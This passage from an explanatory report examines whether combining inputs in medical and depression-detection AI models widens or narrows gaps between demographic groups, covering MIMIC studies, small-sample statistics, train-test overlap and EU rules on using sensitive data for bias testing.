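| Booth and colleagues | Voice and face added to words | Accuracy gap 0.04, selection ratio 0.87 | 0.09 and 0.76 | Widened |
| Booth and colleagues | Words and face added to voice | 0.07 and 0.87 | 0.09 and 0.76 | Widened |
| Booth and colleagues | Words and voice added to face | 0.15 and 0.52 | 0.09 and 0.76 | Narrowed |
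| Booth and colleagues, gendered features removed | Eight voice features added to words | 0.01 and 0.85 | 0.00 and 0.87 | No clear change |
| Jiang and colleagues | All inputs combined by vote | Varied by input and attribute | Not consistently fairer | No consistent change |
| Kwok and colleagues | EEG only | Measured | No combination | Not tested |
| Nurfidausi and colleagues | EEG, speech and words | No groups compared | No groups compared | Not tested |
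| Haghbin and colleagues | Sound and words | Combination only | Measured | Unknown |
| Mu and colleagues | Face, heart rate, voice and words | One model per label | One model per label | Unknown |

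## What have studies of hospital data found?

In hospital data, adding an input usually makes a model more accurate, but the gaps between groups widened in some studies and narrowed in others. Much of the evidence comes from MIMIC, a family of public databases with anonymised records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, covering intensive care stays, emergency visits, chest X-rays and heart recordings. Studies that all use MIMIC can't confirm one another as well as studies from different hospitals could. When they disagree, the cause is more likely to be the choice of patients, inputs, tasks or measures than the hospital.

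### Records and X-rays in intensive care

In *When Does Multimodal Learning Help in Healthcare?* (2026), Yin, Xu and colleagues built CareBench, a benchmark that compares 14 ways of combining medical records with chest X-rays. They started with 73,181 intensive care stays and excluded planned admissions, repeat stays, stays shorter than 48 hours and those with incomplete or implausible records. Of the remaining 26,947 stays, only 7,149 had a suitable X-ray from around the time of admission. The records supply hourly measurements such as heart rate, blood pressure and urine output, while the X-ray is a single image.

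The models predicted which of 25 conditions a patient had, whether the patient would die in hospital and how much longer the patient would stay. Yin and colleagues also trained models on one input at a time. One of these was a Transformer, a neural network suited to sequences, which received only the records. Their simplest fusion method joins the two representations and trains both branches together. They call this late fusion, but it is intermediate fusion as defined earlier.

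They measured accuracy mainly by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores roughly the proportion of patients who have the condition. On the 25 conditions, the records-only Transformer reached 0.472, the X-ray model 0.400 and the best fused model, InfoReg, 0.495. Adding the X-ray helped most with conditions that show in the chest. For congestive heart failure, AUPRC rose from 0.705 to 0.742, but for sepsis no fused model scored above 0.576, compared with 0.566 for the Transformer.

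Yin and colleagues then measured the difference in performance between the best-served and worst-served racial groups. Every fused model had a larger AUPRC gap than the records-only Transformer. Four of them, including InfoReg, also had larger gaps in true positive rate, false positive rate and calibration, which is how well predicted probabilities match actual outcomes. InfoReg slows learning from the input that would otherwise dominate training. As with the glaucoma models, this more even learning improved accuracy without narrowing the gaps between groups.

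The AUPRC result is weaker evidence of amplification than it looks, because precision depends on how common a condition is in each group. For a base rate $\pi$, a true positive rate $t$ and a false positive rate $f$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Suppose a condition affects 20% of one group and 10% of another, and a model has a true-positive rate of $t = 0.8$ and a false-positive rate of $f = 0.3$ in both. Its precision is 40% in the first group and 23% in the second. If adding an X-ray lowers $f$ to 0.2 in both groups, precision rises to 50% and 31%. The precision gap grows from 17 to 19 percentage points, even though the false-positive rate fell equally in both groups.

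The 14 comparisons also share one baseline and one set of patients. If the Transformer happened to have an unusually small gap in this sample, all 14 fused models would look worse by comparison. Yin and colleagues show the gaps in a chart without giving the values. They tested fairness only for race, on the 25 conditions, in the 7,149 stays with X-rays, so the result may not hold for sex or age, for predictions of death, or for the three quarters of patients who had no X-ray.

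For nearly all the models, the racial gap was larger in true positive rates than in false positive rates. Yin and colleagues conclude that the main problem is under-detection in some groups. However, *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) reports almost the reverse for 117 models that read chest X-rays from the same hospital. None had a significant racial difference in true positive rates, but 107 had one in false positive rates. The typical gap was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding.

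The choice of cut-off could explain much of this disagreement. If a model flags few people, false positive rates are close to zero in every group, so a large gap can appear only in sensitivity. If it flags many, sensitivity is high in every group and the gap appears in false positive rates instead. Chance also matters, because researchers estimate sensitivity only from patients who have the condition. With fewer such patients, the measured gap tends to be larger but is less often statistically significant.

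Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Multimodal Public Electronic Health Records*, had more reassuring results with intensive care data from the same hospital. They compared the share of patients flagged and the error rates by age, gender and race, and found that extra inputs introduced no additional bias in models predicting death and long stays. Adding radiology reports to vital signs and demographic data raised the AUROC for death from 0.878 to 0.894, and adding X-rays as well gave at most 0.892.

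Yu and colleagues gave even their simplest model the patients' demographic data, while the record features in CareBench don't include age, sex or race. In CareBench, the X-ray may therefore have supplied demographic information that the records revealed only indirectly. Giving the CareBench Transformer each patient's age, sex and race and measuring its gaps again would test this.

### Equal rates from a useless input

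Sampath, Pratheesh and colleagues (2025), in *The Multimodal Paradox*, added inputs one at a time to see how accuracy and fairness changed. The model predicted whether an emergency patient would be admitted to hospital or sent home in one MIMIC dataset, and whether a patient would need intensive care within 24 hours in another. The researchers turned every input into text, for example by having an AI model write a report on each X-ray, then encoded the texts and joined the representations (intermediate fusion).

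They also tested each input alone. The table gives some of the results, with White patients before non-White patients in each pair.

| Dataset and input | AUROC | Share flagged | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission, vital signs | 0.722 | 51.7% / 51.0% | 64.0% / 63.0% |
| Admission, triage | 0.764 | 58.6% / 54.5% | 73.7% / 69.1% |
| Admission, diagnosis codes | 0.854 | 67.8% / 68.9% | 88.5% / 88.2% |
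| Admission, X-ray | 0.513 | 100% / 100% | 99.9% / 100% |
| Intensive care, ECG | 0.618 | 6.3% / 4.7% | 10.3% / 8.1% |
| Intensive care, vital signs | 0.799 | 45.0% / 29.7% | 69.4% / 56.5% |

The X-ray model predicted admission for practically everyone. Like the TikTok classifier that flagged every clip, it passes statistical parity and equal opportunity almost perfectly but can hardly tell who will be admitted. The F1 score doesn't expose the problem either. If a share $\pi$ of patients are admitted, flagging everyone gives

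$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}.$$

The X-ray model's F1 was 0.756, the score that flagging every patient would give if 61% were admitted. The model using vital signs scored only 0.693, even though vital signs carry real information. A fairness table should therefore always include a measure such as AUROC or balanced accuracy, on which flagging everyone scores no better than chance.

Sampath and colleagues report that accuracy rose in both datasets as they added inputs, while fairness changed differently. In the intensive care data, they found an upward trend in statistical parity and true positive rates, which they interpret as a sign that more inputs contribute to fairness. But these are rates for each group, and their rise doesn't show that the gap between groups shrank. The ECG model flags few people of any race, so its rates can't differ by many points between groups. The vital signs model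 has much higher rates, and its gap in true positive rates is 12.9 points, compared with 2.2 for the ECG model. The ratio of non-White to White patients' true positive rates is similar for the two inputs, at 0.79 for the ECG and 0.81 for vital signs. These are single-input results, but a fused model that relies mostly on vital signs could have a similar gap.

In the admission data, the reported gap between White and non-White patients widened as the model received more inputs. The starting point explains part of this trend. With only the X-ray, the model flagged everyone, so there was no gap. Any informative input would make it flag fewer people, and a gap would appear unless the share flagged fell equally in both groups.

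They also credit diagnosis codes and arrival details with reversing an early fall in true positive rates. With arrival details alone, the model caught 99.8% of admitted White patients and 99.9% of admitted non-White patients, far more than with vital signs. The arrival details may include something staff recorded after deciding to admit the patient, which is worth checking.

To imitate missing data, Sampath and colleagues hid each input at random when testing the finished models. Accuracy and the groups' true positive rates fell in both datasets, even with only one or two inputs missing. They also call this a decline in fairness. Lower true positive rates do harm the patients whom the model overlooks, but the gap between groups could have widened or narrowed. Random hiding also affects all patients equally on average, while in a real hospital an input is missing because of someone's decision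 or a lack of equipment.

### Is it fairer if one group does worse?

Heart failure has two main types. In one, the heart pumps out too little of its blood with each beat (reduced ejection fraction), and in the other this share is normal (preserved ejection fraction). The treatments differ, and doctors normally tell the types apart with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. In *Discriminating HFrEF vs HFpEF from chest radiographs*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 3,853 hospital admissions from MIMIC to test whether a chest X-ray could distinguish the two types where ultrasound is scarce.

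The researchers trained a neural network on the X-rays, adding slightly rotated, stretched and shifted copies of the images to make it more robust. They trained a separate random forest on age, sex, race and other illnesses. Their fused model averages the two models' probabilities, a method called late fusion. They also repeated the experiment without race in the random forest's inputs. The table shows AUROC.

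| Group | Test patients | X-ray only | Fused | Fused, without race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 347 | 0.654 | 0.758 | 0.694 |
| Black | 50 | 0.777 | 0.712 | 0.740 |
| White | 243 | 0.647 | 0.736 | 0.682 |
| Up to 65 | 109 | 0.737 | 0.849 | 0.782 |
| 65 to 80 | 124 | 0.574 | 0.656 | 0.579 |
| Over 80 | 114 | 0.654 | 0.769 | 0.733 |
| Women | 195 | 0.628 | 0.730 | 0.665 |
| Men | 152 | 0.600 | 0.724 | 0.617 |

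Fusion cut the difference between Black and White patients from 0.130 to 0.024. About 60% of the reduction came from better results for White patients, and about 40% came from worse results for Black patients, who had better results before fusion. Narrowing a gap by worsening results for the better-off group is called levelling down.

Whether this counts as an improvement depends on the goal. The fused model is better for the average patient, and it raises the lower of the two groups' AUROCs from 0.647 to 0.712, so someone who cares most about the worst result would choose it. But Black patients do worse with it and get nothing in return. A hospital could avoid this loss by using the X-ray model for Black patients, with an AUROC of 0.777, and the fused model for White patients, with an AUROC of 0.736. Compared with using the fused model for everyone, Black patients would do better and White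 patients equally well, although the gap would be slightly larger, at 0.041. Many hospitals would reject choosing a model by race, but the fused model already uses race as an input.

The data include too few Black patients (50) to be sure that these differences are real. The 95% range for the original gap of 0.130, calculated from the published confidence intervals, is about −0.01 to 0.27. In the 117 X-ray models from the same hospital, the typical racial gap in AUROC was 0.060, compared with 0.046 expected by chance, and no model's gap was statistically significant. Some of the narrowing may therefore have occurred because the original gap was unusually large by chance.

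Removing race lowered the AUROC for White patients from 0.736 to 0.682 and raised it for Black patients from 0.712 to 0.740. The drop for White patients is puzzling because they all have the same value for race in this study, so race can't directly help to rank one above another. It could help indirectly, if the random forest learned different rules for different groups, but the drop could also come from chance or from retraining the forest. Shu and colleagues suggest that race stands in for social and clinical factors that the records don't capture, and warn that using it can build existing inequities into the predictions.

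The gain across all patients, from 0.654 to 0.758, partly reflects differences between groups. In the full dataset, 70% of the women had the preserved type, compared with 47% of the men. Guessing "preserved" for every woman and "reduced" for every man would give an AUROC of 0.62 without using a scan or any other clinical data. The X-ray network without the altered copies reached only 0.627. A model can raise its overall AUROC by ranking women above men, but this doesn't help a doctor distinguish between two women. This is one reason the fused model scores higher overall than within either sex.

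With fusion, the AUROC gap between the best-served and worst-served age groups grew from 0.163 to 0.193, although all three groups improved. The AUROC gap between the sexes fell from 0.028 to 0.006. But at the study's common cut-off of 0.5, the fused model had a sensitivity of 94% for women and 67% for men, compared with 87% and 63% for the X-ray alone, so the sensitivity gap grew from 24 to 27 points. AUROC measures only how well the model ranks patients within each sex. If the model generally gives women higher scores than men, a single cut-off produces very different errors for each sex.

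The fused model's other published results for men at that cut-off are an accuracy of 0.704, a sensitivity of 0.672 and a specificity (the share of negative cases it gets right) of 0.670. Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, so it can't be higher than both. At least one of these figures must be wrong or come from a different cut-off.

### Pulmonary embolism

Cahan, Klang and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal fusion models for pulmonary embolism mortality prediction*, used CT scans and records from 358 patients with pulmonary embolism (a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs) at an Israeli hospital to predict who would die within 30 days. Their best model, which used intermediate fusion, had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.87 for the records alone and 0.82 for the scans alone. A weighted average of the scan and record predictions had an AUROC of 0.85, slightly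 lower than the records alone.

They compared this model with PESI, a standard clinical score for the severity of an embolism, and its simplified version.

| Predictor | Men | Women | Up to 50 | 50 to 70 | Over 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fused model | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| PESI | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Simplified PESI | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.60 |

The fused model's largest gap is 0.03, while PESI's is 0.21 and the simplified score's is 0.33. This is the relevant comparison for a hospital that now relies on these scores, and it favours the model, but it doesn't show that fusion narrowed a gap, because Cahan and colleagues give no group results for the scans or the records alone. A model that ranks nearly everyone correctly also has little room for a gap in AUROC. The test set had only 72 patients, 10 of whom died. With those 10 deaths split across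 three age groups, a single misjudged patient could change the comparison.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *RadFusion*, tested each input separately and compared the results across demographic groups. Their models detected embolisms from CT scans, from medical records, or by averaging the predictions from the two. The test set had 190 cases from Stanford, 110 of them positive. They repeated the analysis without the patients who had only the smallest clots, which doctors often leave untreated. Their tables give the size of each gap in sensitivity but not which group had the higher sensitivity. The table below uses the groups' sensitivities to show both, with gaps in percentage points.

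| Cases | Comparison | CT scan | Records | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Women minus men | +5.2 | +11.6 | +5.9 |
| All | Other races minus White | +15.8 | +0.9 | +3.0 |
| All | Over 80 minus younger | +8.0 | −4.8 | −1.5 |
| Without smallest clots | Women minus men | +10.0 | +4.4 | +0.8 |
| Without smallest clots | Other races minus White | +17.8 | −7.6 | +1.7 |
| Without smallest clots | Over 80 minus younger | +4.7 | −0.6 | +2.3 |

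The fused model's gap never exceeds the larger of its two branches' gaps, so this study found no amplification in sensitivity. In three of the six rows, the branches favour opposite groups and the average falls in between. The clearest case is the comparison by race that excludes the smallest clots, where the branches have gaps of 17.8 and 7.6 points in opposite directions and the fused model has a gap of 1.7 points. This looks like masking. If it is, using the scan without the records would expose the scan's larger gap.

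In the same cases, the gap between women and men probably shrank for a different reason. Both branches detected a larger share of affected women than of affected men, so their gaps couldn't cancel each other out. But the fused model detected about 95% of the affected patients of each sex, and rates that close to 100% can't differ much. It reached those rates partly by raising more false alarms than either branch.

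These gaps are also based on few patients, since the full test set had only 31 patients of other races with an embolism. The scan's gap of 15.8 points therefore has a 95% range of about −4 to +36, and the apparent cancellation could be partly chance. Zhou and colleagues note that fusion didn't consistently make the results fairer than using a single input.

### When a missing scan reveals the group

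Muneer, Waqas and colleagues (2026), in *From classical machine learning to emerging foundation models*, describe what they call "modality-access bias" in cancer research. Well-resourced hospitals are more likely to offer advanced scans and genetic tests, so patients with a complete set of inputs tend to have better access to care already. A model that learns mainly from such patients may work less well for everyone else.

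Complete data can be scarce even within one hospital. In *Loud or Silent?*, Bui, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) wanted to pair echocardiograms with ECGs in MIMIC. They found 6,324 echocardiograms from patients who also had an ECG at some point, but only 1,678 of those echocardiograms had an ECG within 24 hours. An ECG is cheap and routine, while an echocardiogram needs special equipment and trained staff. When they removed the echocardiogram from a model trained on both, the model's error in estimating how well the heart pumps nearly doubled.

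They also distinguish two ways a model can fail after losing an input. In a loud failure, the wrong prediction falls near the cut-off, where a doctor might take a second look. In a silent failure, the prediction is far on the wrong side of the cut-off, and nothing about it suggests an error. Patients at a hospital without echocardiography would face more errors of both kinds, and the silent ones would be harder to catch.

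Unequal access can create a group gap even if the model never uses race or sex. Suppose it detects a share $t_1$ of sick patients who have a scan and a smaller share $t_0$ of those who don't, with no difference between groups in either case. If shares $q_A$ and $q_B$ of the sick patients in groups A and B have a scan, the true positive rates differ by

$$(t_1 - t_0)(q_A - q_B).$$

If a model detects 90% of sick patients who have a scan and 70% of those who don't, and 80% of group A but 50% of group B have scans, it finds 86% of sick patients in A and 80% in B. A fairness test restricted to patients with a scan would find no gap. CareBench measured racial gaps only in patients with X-rays, so it couldn't have detected this kind of gap. Zubair and colleagues likewise state that their MultiFair method doesn't assume that access to inputs differs between groups.

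Like a missing laboratory test, a missing scan is a clue to group membership. If groups A and B are equally large and each group's scan rate applies to all its members, 71% of the patients without a scan belong to group B. Filling in the missing data doesn't stop a network from detecting that the scan is absent. For fusion methods that need both inputs, Yin and colleagues replaced the features of a missing X-ray with zeros, which a network can easily learn to recognise.

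Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, compared how often Black and White emergency patients had blood tests at the MIMIC hospital in Boston and at a hospital in Michigan. In Boston, 69.6% of White patients and 60.5% of Black patients had a complete blood count. Much of this difference came from age, symptoms and urgency. When the researchers matched patients on these and on sex, the rates were 63.0% and 61.3%. Black patients were slightly more likely to have a troponin test, which detects heart damage (19.3% against 17.2%). The results from Michigan were similar.

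With differences of about two points, any single missing blood test is a very weak clue to race. If the groups were equally large, a patient without a blood count would have about a 51% chance of being Black in the matched data and 57% in the unmatched data. The unmatched figure matters more for leakage because a model learns from patients as they arrive. Many missing tests together could be a stronger clue. Access to scans may also differ more than access to blood tests, but Chang and colleagues didn't measure scans.

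Unequal testing can affect the labels too. If developers count patients without a test as healthy, a group that receives fewer tests will seem to have less disease. In the matched data from Boston, 10.3% of White patients and 9.5% of Black patients had blood cultures, which detect serious infections. Hospital admission, the label in one of the two datasets that Sampath and colleagues used, is a doctor's decision. Among the matched patients, 37.7% of White patients and 35.0% of Black patients were admitted. If some of that difference reflects unequal treatment, a model that reproduces the decisions perfectly will show no gap in true positive rates but will still miss Black patients who should have been admitted.

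## How should such a system be tested, and how far can published scores be trusted?

A sound test compares each input alone with each combination of inputs, uses people who were not in the training data, and reports the uncertainty of every figure. Few published studies do all of this. In depression detection, many fairness scores are based on about a dozen people per group, and some of the published ratios can't be right.

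### A test in six steps

1. Split the data by person, so that everything recorded from one person, in every modality, is either in the training set or in the test set. The same rule applies to recordings that developers use to pretrain a branch. Without this step, all later figures may partly describe how well the model recognises individuals.
2. Train probes for each protected attribute on every branch, on the fused representation and on the final score. They show where the attribute is available, and whether it returns after fusion when a developer has removed it from one branch. Error rates can't show this, because a model may carry an attribute without using it.
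3. Measure the group gaps for each modality alone, each combination and the full model. Three modalities give seven versions, and five give 31. Only this comparison can reveal amplification. All versions need the same rule for setting the cut-off, such as flagging the same share of people, since moving the cut-off can change a gap by itself.
4. Run the full model again with each input missing, and fill the hole exactly as the finished system would. A separate voice-only model shows what the voice can contribute. The full model without its video shows what happens to people when a camera fails, including any gap that the video had been masking.
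5. Swap or alter one input and leave the others unchanged. A probe shows that a model could use the sex cues in a voice, and this step shows whether it does.
6. Report each group's rates with head counts and intervals. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the gaps from the earlier steps are larger than chance would produce.

Swapping needs a control. Putting a man's voice into a woman's interview changes the apparent sex of the voice, but it also introduces a different speaker whose voice may not fit the face or the lip movements. Another woman's voice also introduces a different speaker, but keeps the sex the same. If $f$ is the model's score and $r$ is the rest of the interview, the effect of the voice's sex is

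$$\Delta = \overline{f(v_{\text{man}}, r)} - \overline{f(v_{\text{woman}}, r)},$$

where each average runs over other people's voices with the same diagnosis. Researchers should calculate $\Delta$ separately for men's and women's interviews, because opposite effects would cancel in a joint average. One weakness remains: the training data probably contained few women's faces with men's voices, so the model may behave oddly for that reason alone.

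Swapping a demographic attribute works best for speech, where voice cloning can change the voice and keep the words fixed. In a medical record, changing the sex field leaves the haemoglobin level and the prostate test in place, and these can still reveal the patient's sex. For EEG, nobody knows how to alter only the part of the signal that reveals sex.

### What eleven people can show

The MODMA EEG data that Kwok and colleagues used contain 11 depressed women and 13 depressed men. Suppose a model detects 9 of the women, or 82%. For a detected share $\hat p$ of $n$ people, a standard 95% interval (Wilson's) is

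$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96,$$

which gives a range of about 52% to 95%. The model might miss one depressed woman in twenty or nearly half of them.

If the model also detects 12 of the 13 men, the ratio of true positive rates is 0.89, within the usual passing range of 0.80 to 1.20. If it missed one more woman, the ratio would be 0.79 and the model would fail. The 95% interval for the difference in true positive rates between women and men runs from −41 to +18 percentage points, so we can't tell from these data whether the model is fair or very unfair.

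To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 90% and 80%, a study would need about 200 depressed people of each sex, but MODMA has 24 depressed people in total.

Cutting recordings into pieces hides this problem. A five-minute recording contains 300 one-second pieces, so 11 women supply 3,300. If a researcher treated the pieces as separate people, the interval around 82% would shrink to between 80.5% and 83.1%. But pieces from one person resemble one another. If $m$ pieces from each of $n$ people have a correlation of $\rho$, they carry as much information as

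$$\frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent pieces. With $\rho = 0.5$, the 3,300 pieces are worth about 22. Researchers can avoid the error by repeatedly resampling whole people, with all their pieces, and recalculating the gap each time. To compare a fused model with a single-modality one, they should use the same resampled people for both.

Kwok and colleagues probably scored segments of each person's recording rather than each person as a whole. They trained one model in batches of 128 examples, although the MODMA dataset has only 53 people. They also report an accuracy of 0.995 on the Mumtaz dataset, which has 58 people, so a single misclassified person would lower accuracy to 0.983. They give no confidence intervals, which makes their fairness ratios look more precise than the number of people allows.

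Splitting a small dataset several times, as in cross-validation, can also leave too few people in each test set to measure a group's error rate well. If nine healthy women are divided among five test sets, each set has only one or two of them, so its false positive rate for healthy women can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Researchers should pool the predictions for all nine women and calculate one rate, instead of averaging the five separate rates.

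### Ratios of 285 and infinity

A ratio becomes unstable when its denominator is close to zero, as two models in the EEG study show. The last column is the women's false positive rate divided by the men's.

| Dataset and model | Version | Accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mumtaz, 1DCNN-LSTM | Uncorrected | 0.995 | Infinite |
| Mumtaz, 1DCNN-LSTM | With data augmentation | 0.994 | 0 |
| MODMA, GTSAN | Uncorrected | 0.984 | Infinite |
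| MODMA, GTSAN | With data augmentation | 0.981 | 0 |

Data augmentation changed the models' scores from infinitely unfair to healthy women to infinitely unfair to healthy men, but a handful of false alarms, falling on women in one version and on men in the other, is enough to produce these ratios. Accuracy hardly changed, and the true positive rates of women and men stayed close. Both uncorrected models had a precision of 1.000, so at most about 1 flag in 2,000 was wrong.

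A difference in error rates, reported with a confidence interval, is more informative than a ratio. Suppose a model wrongly flags 1 of 9 healthy women and none of 20 healthy men. The ratio is infinite, but the difference is 11 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −7 to +44. The interval includes zero, so the test is too small to show whether the error rates for women and men really differ.

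In *FairReFuse*, Cheong and colleagues report that a late-fusion ensemble had a statistical parity ratio of 284.78 on DAIC-WOZ and 281.78 on E-DAIC, while stacking, their other simple late-fusion model, scored 0.00 on both. The researchers attribute these scores to small denominators in small datasets and call existing fairness measures inadequate for such data.

Small denominators alone can't explain the reported ratio of 284.78. DAIC-WOZ, as used in the paper, has 185 people, about 87 women and 98 men. The largest finite ratio between the rates at which a model flags women and men occurs when it flags every woman and only one man, which gives $1/(1/98) = 98$. Software that replaces a zero denominator with a tiny constant could produce 284.78, but the paper doesn't mention such a step.

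The figure also conflicts with others for the same model. A precision of 0.58 and a recall of 0.21 imply that the ensemble flagged about 7% of people, if the test set resembled the whole dataset. Its true positive rates for the two sexes were nearly equal, with a ratio of 1.10, so it must have flagged at least 3% of the men. The parity ratio could therefore be no more than about 4. The score of 0.00 for stacking is also hard to reconcile with its reported equal opportunity ratio of 1.05. A score of 0.00 means that the model flagged practically nobody of one sex, but then it would also have caught practically none of that sex's depressed people, and the equal opportunity ratio would be near 0.

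Readers can run checks like these on any paper that publishes several measures. For each group, the true positive rate depends on the share flagged, $s_g$, the group's precision and its base rate:

$$\text{TPR}_g = \frac{\text{precision}_g \times s_g}{\pi_g}.$$

The equal opportunity ratio should therefore follow the parity ratio only loosely, since models differ in how precise they are for each sex. *FAIRWELL* (Cheong, Mogharabin and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training fairer multimodal models, reports results for many unrelated models. On MODMA, 11 of them have non-zero ratios, and in 10 of those the equal opportunity ratio is 0.75 times the parity ratio, within rounding. On D-Vlog, the factor is about 2.2 for 13 of 16 models. These constant factors are more likely to come from a shared calculation than from so many models having the same balance of precision between the sexes. Until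 someone explains the pattern, the equal opportunity column adds little to the parity column.

### The same person in training and test

If a researcher cuts EEG recordings into one-second pieces and randomly assigns 20% of them to the test set, almost everyone will have pieces in both the training and test sets. For a person with 300 pieces, the chance that all of them land in the training set is $0.8^{300}$, or about 1 in $10^{29}$. A network can then learn to recognize each person's EEG and give their test pieces the diagnosis attached to their training pieces.

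Suppose the model recognises a depressed person in this way with probability $r$, and otherwise detects depression at its true rate $t$. The measured rate is

$$r + (1-r)\,t.$$

With $r = 0.9$, a detector that would catch 60% of new patients appears to catch 96%. The overlap also multiplies group gaps by $1-r$. If the detector would really catch 70% of depressed men and 50% of depressed women, its measured detection rates are 97% and 95%. The ratio of women's to men's rates rises from 0.71, a clear failure, to 0.98.

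Overlap can also create a gap between the sexes. Suppose the true rate is 60% for both, but women's recordings are noisier, so the model recognises 95% of the men and only 80% of the women. The test then shows 98% for men and 92% for women.

*FAIRWELL* states that earlier work on MODMA did not keep the people in the training and test sets separate, and that its own split does. It lists accuracies of 0.54 to 0.79 for MODMA, while the uncorrected models of Kwok and colleagues scored 0.91 to 0.98. Always answering "healthy" would score 0.55, since 29 of the 53 people were healthy.

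Overlap would produce that contrast, but the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of overlap. The *FAIRWELL* comparison used EEG with speech, while Kwok and colleagues used EEG alone, and the models differed too. Kwok and colleagues also don't state whether their splits separate people. To measure the effect, someone would have to train one model twice on the same recordings, splitting them once by person and once by piece.

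A quicker check needs only one dataset. The researcher assigns each person a random diagnosis, the same for all of that person's pieces, and retrains the model. With a proper split, accuracy should fall to chance. If it stays high, the model is recognising people.

Overlap between training and test sets can occur in video data as well as EEG. Some people in D-Vlog posted several vlogs, so splitting the data by vlog could put one person's videos in both sets. Meyberg's split by YouTube channel avoids this.

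### Which groups, and which measure?

A model can perform equally well for men and women, and for older and younger people, but still perform worse for some combinations of sex and age. Suppose a detector catches 90% of depressed younger women and older men, but only 60% of depressed older women and younger men. If the four groups are equally large, the detection rate is 75% for each sex and each age group, so comparing results by sex and by age separately shows no difference.

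To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 60%, a study needs about 30 depressed people in each of the two groups it compares. Adding more attributes quickly makes this impractical. Two sexes, three age bands and four racial groups make 24 combinations, and separating depressed from healthy people makes 48. Even D-Vlog would average only 20 vlogs in each. A realistic study picks a few combinations in advance, such as those with known problems in diagnosis, and recruits enough people for them.

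Kwok and colleagues and both papers by Cheong and colleagues record everyone as male or female, so their results can't show how the models treat non-binary people. A binary label also combines traits that affect different inputs. Head anatomy affects an EEG and speech habits affect a voice, and for a transgender person these may not all match the recorded label. If 1% of people were non-binary, MODMA would include fewer than one on average and D-Vlog about eight, so testing how models treat non-binary people would require deliberately recruiting them.

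Which model looks fair can depend on the measure used. On Mumtaz, the uncorrected GTSAN model had a statistical parity ratio of 1.05 and an equalised odds ratio of 0.47, while another model, Deep-Asymmetry, had ratios of 1.32 and 0.801. By the usual acceptable range, GTSAN passes on parity and fails on equalised odds, and Deep-Asymmetry does the opposite. A researcher who favoured one model could therefore choose the measure that supports it.

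Kwok and colleagues recommend using several fairness measures, but that helps only if researchers report all of them. If an unfair model has a 50% chance of landing inside the band on each of four measures, and the results are independent, it will pass at least one measure 94% of the time.

Testing many combinations creates false alarms. Testing seven versions of a three-input model with four measures and three attributes makes 84 comparisons, and about four of them would be significant at the 5% level even if no real gap existed. Evaluators can limit this by writing down the main measure, the groups and the cut-off before looking at the results. For a screening tool, the main measure might be the true positive rate, because missing a patient is usually the worst error.

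### Testing without recorded attributes

All this assumes the tester knows each person's sex, age or race. According to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Fairness versus privacy*, sensitive data are often unavailable or of poor quality. A system can still be biased when it isn't given these attributes, but testers need records of them to measure the bias.

van Bekkum (2025), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, gives an example based on a real audit in the Netherlands. A government body looks for students who falsely claim to live away from home in order to get a larger grant. Its system uses the type of education, the student's age and the distance from the parents' home. None of these mentions ethnicity, but each of them, or all three together, might predict it. The only way to find out is to collect the ethnicity of the students and check. Public statistics by postcode wouldn't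 do, because they describe all residents and not just students with grants. The real auditors had no such data and tested for bias against unprotected categories instead. van Bekkum considers this a useful first impression, but not enough to find discrimination against a specific ethnic group.

Testers sometimes infer the missing attribute, for instance sex from the voice or race from a surname and an address. Suppose two groups are equally large, the classifier is right with probability $c$ for both, and its mistakes have nothing to do with how the system treats people. The gap between the inferred groups is then

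$$(2c - 1) \times \text{the true gap}.$$

With the 81% accuracy that van Putten and colleagues reached for sex from EEG, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 6.

When a tester infers people's attributes from the same input the system uses, the tester's mistakes may not be independent of the system's output. A depression detector may treat a woman with a deep voice as it treats men, and a classifier that infers sex from her voice will also label her male. The gap between the inferred groups could then be larger than the real one. Testers therefore need at least a sample of people with known attributes to check their inferences.

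### What EU law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. Van Bekkum finds that these categories include four of the six characteristics protected by EU discrimination law: ethnicity, religion, disability and sexual orientation. The other two, age and gender, are not special categories. A company can therefore test for gaps by age or gender under the GDPR's ordinary rules, but it needs an exception to test by ethnicity. Health data are also a special category, so the diagnoses used to test a depression detector need their own legal basis.

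People can give explicit consent, but van Bekkum notes that organisations often can't obtain valid consent because, for example, a job applicant may not feel free to refuse. The EU's AI Act of 2024 therefore created an exception in Article 10(5), but only for providers of "high-risk" systems, which include many systems used in hiring. Providers are the companies that develop these systems or have them developed.

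The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that article with a broader Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026 according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Providers of high-risk systems may still process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Article 4a extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models, but only where the bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

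Anyone who relies on Article 4a must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical limits restrict reuse, and state-of-the-art measures such as pseudonymisation protect privacy.
- Only authorised people have access, under confidentiality obligations, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
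- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed these data and why others would not have sufficed.

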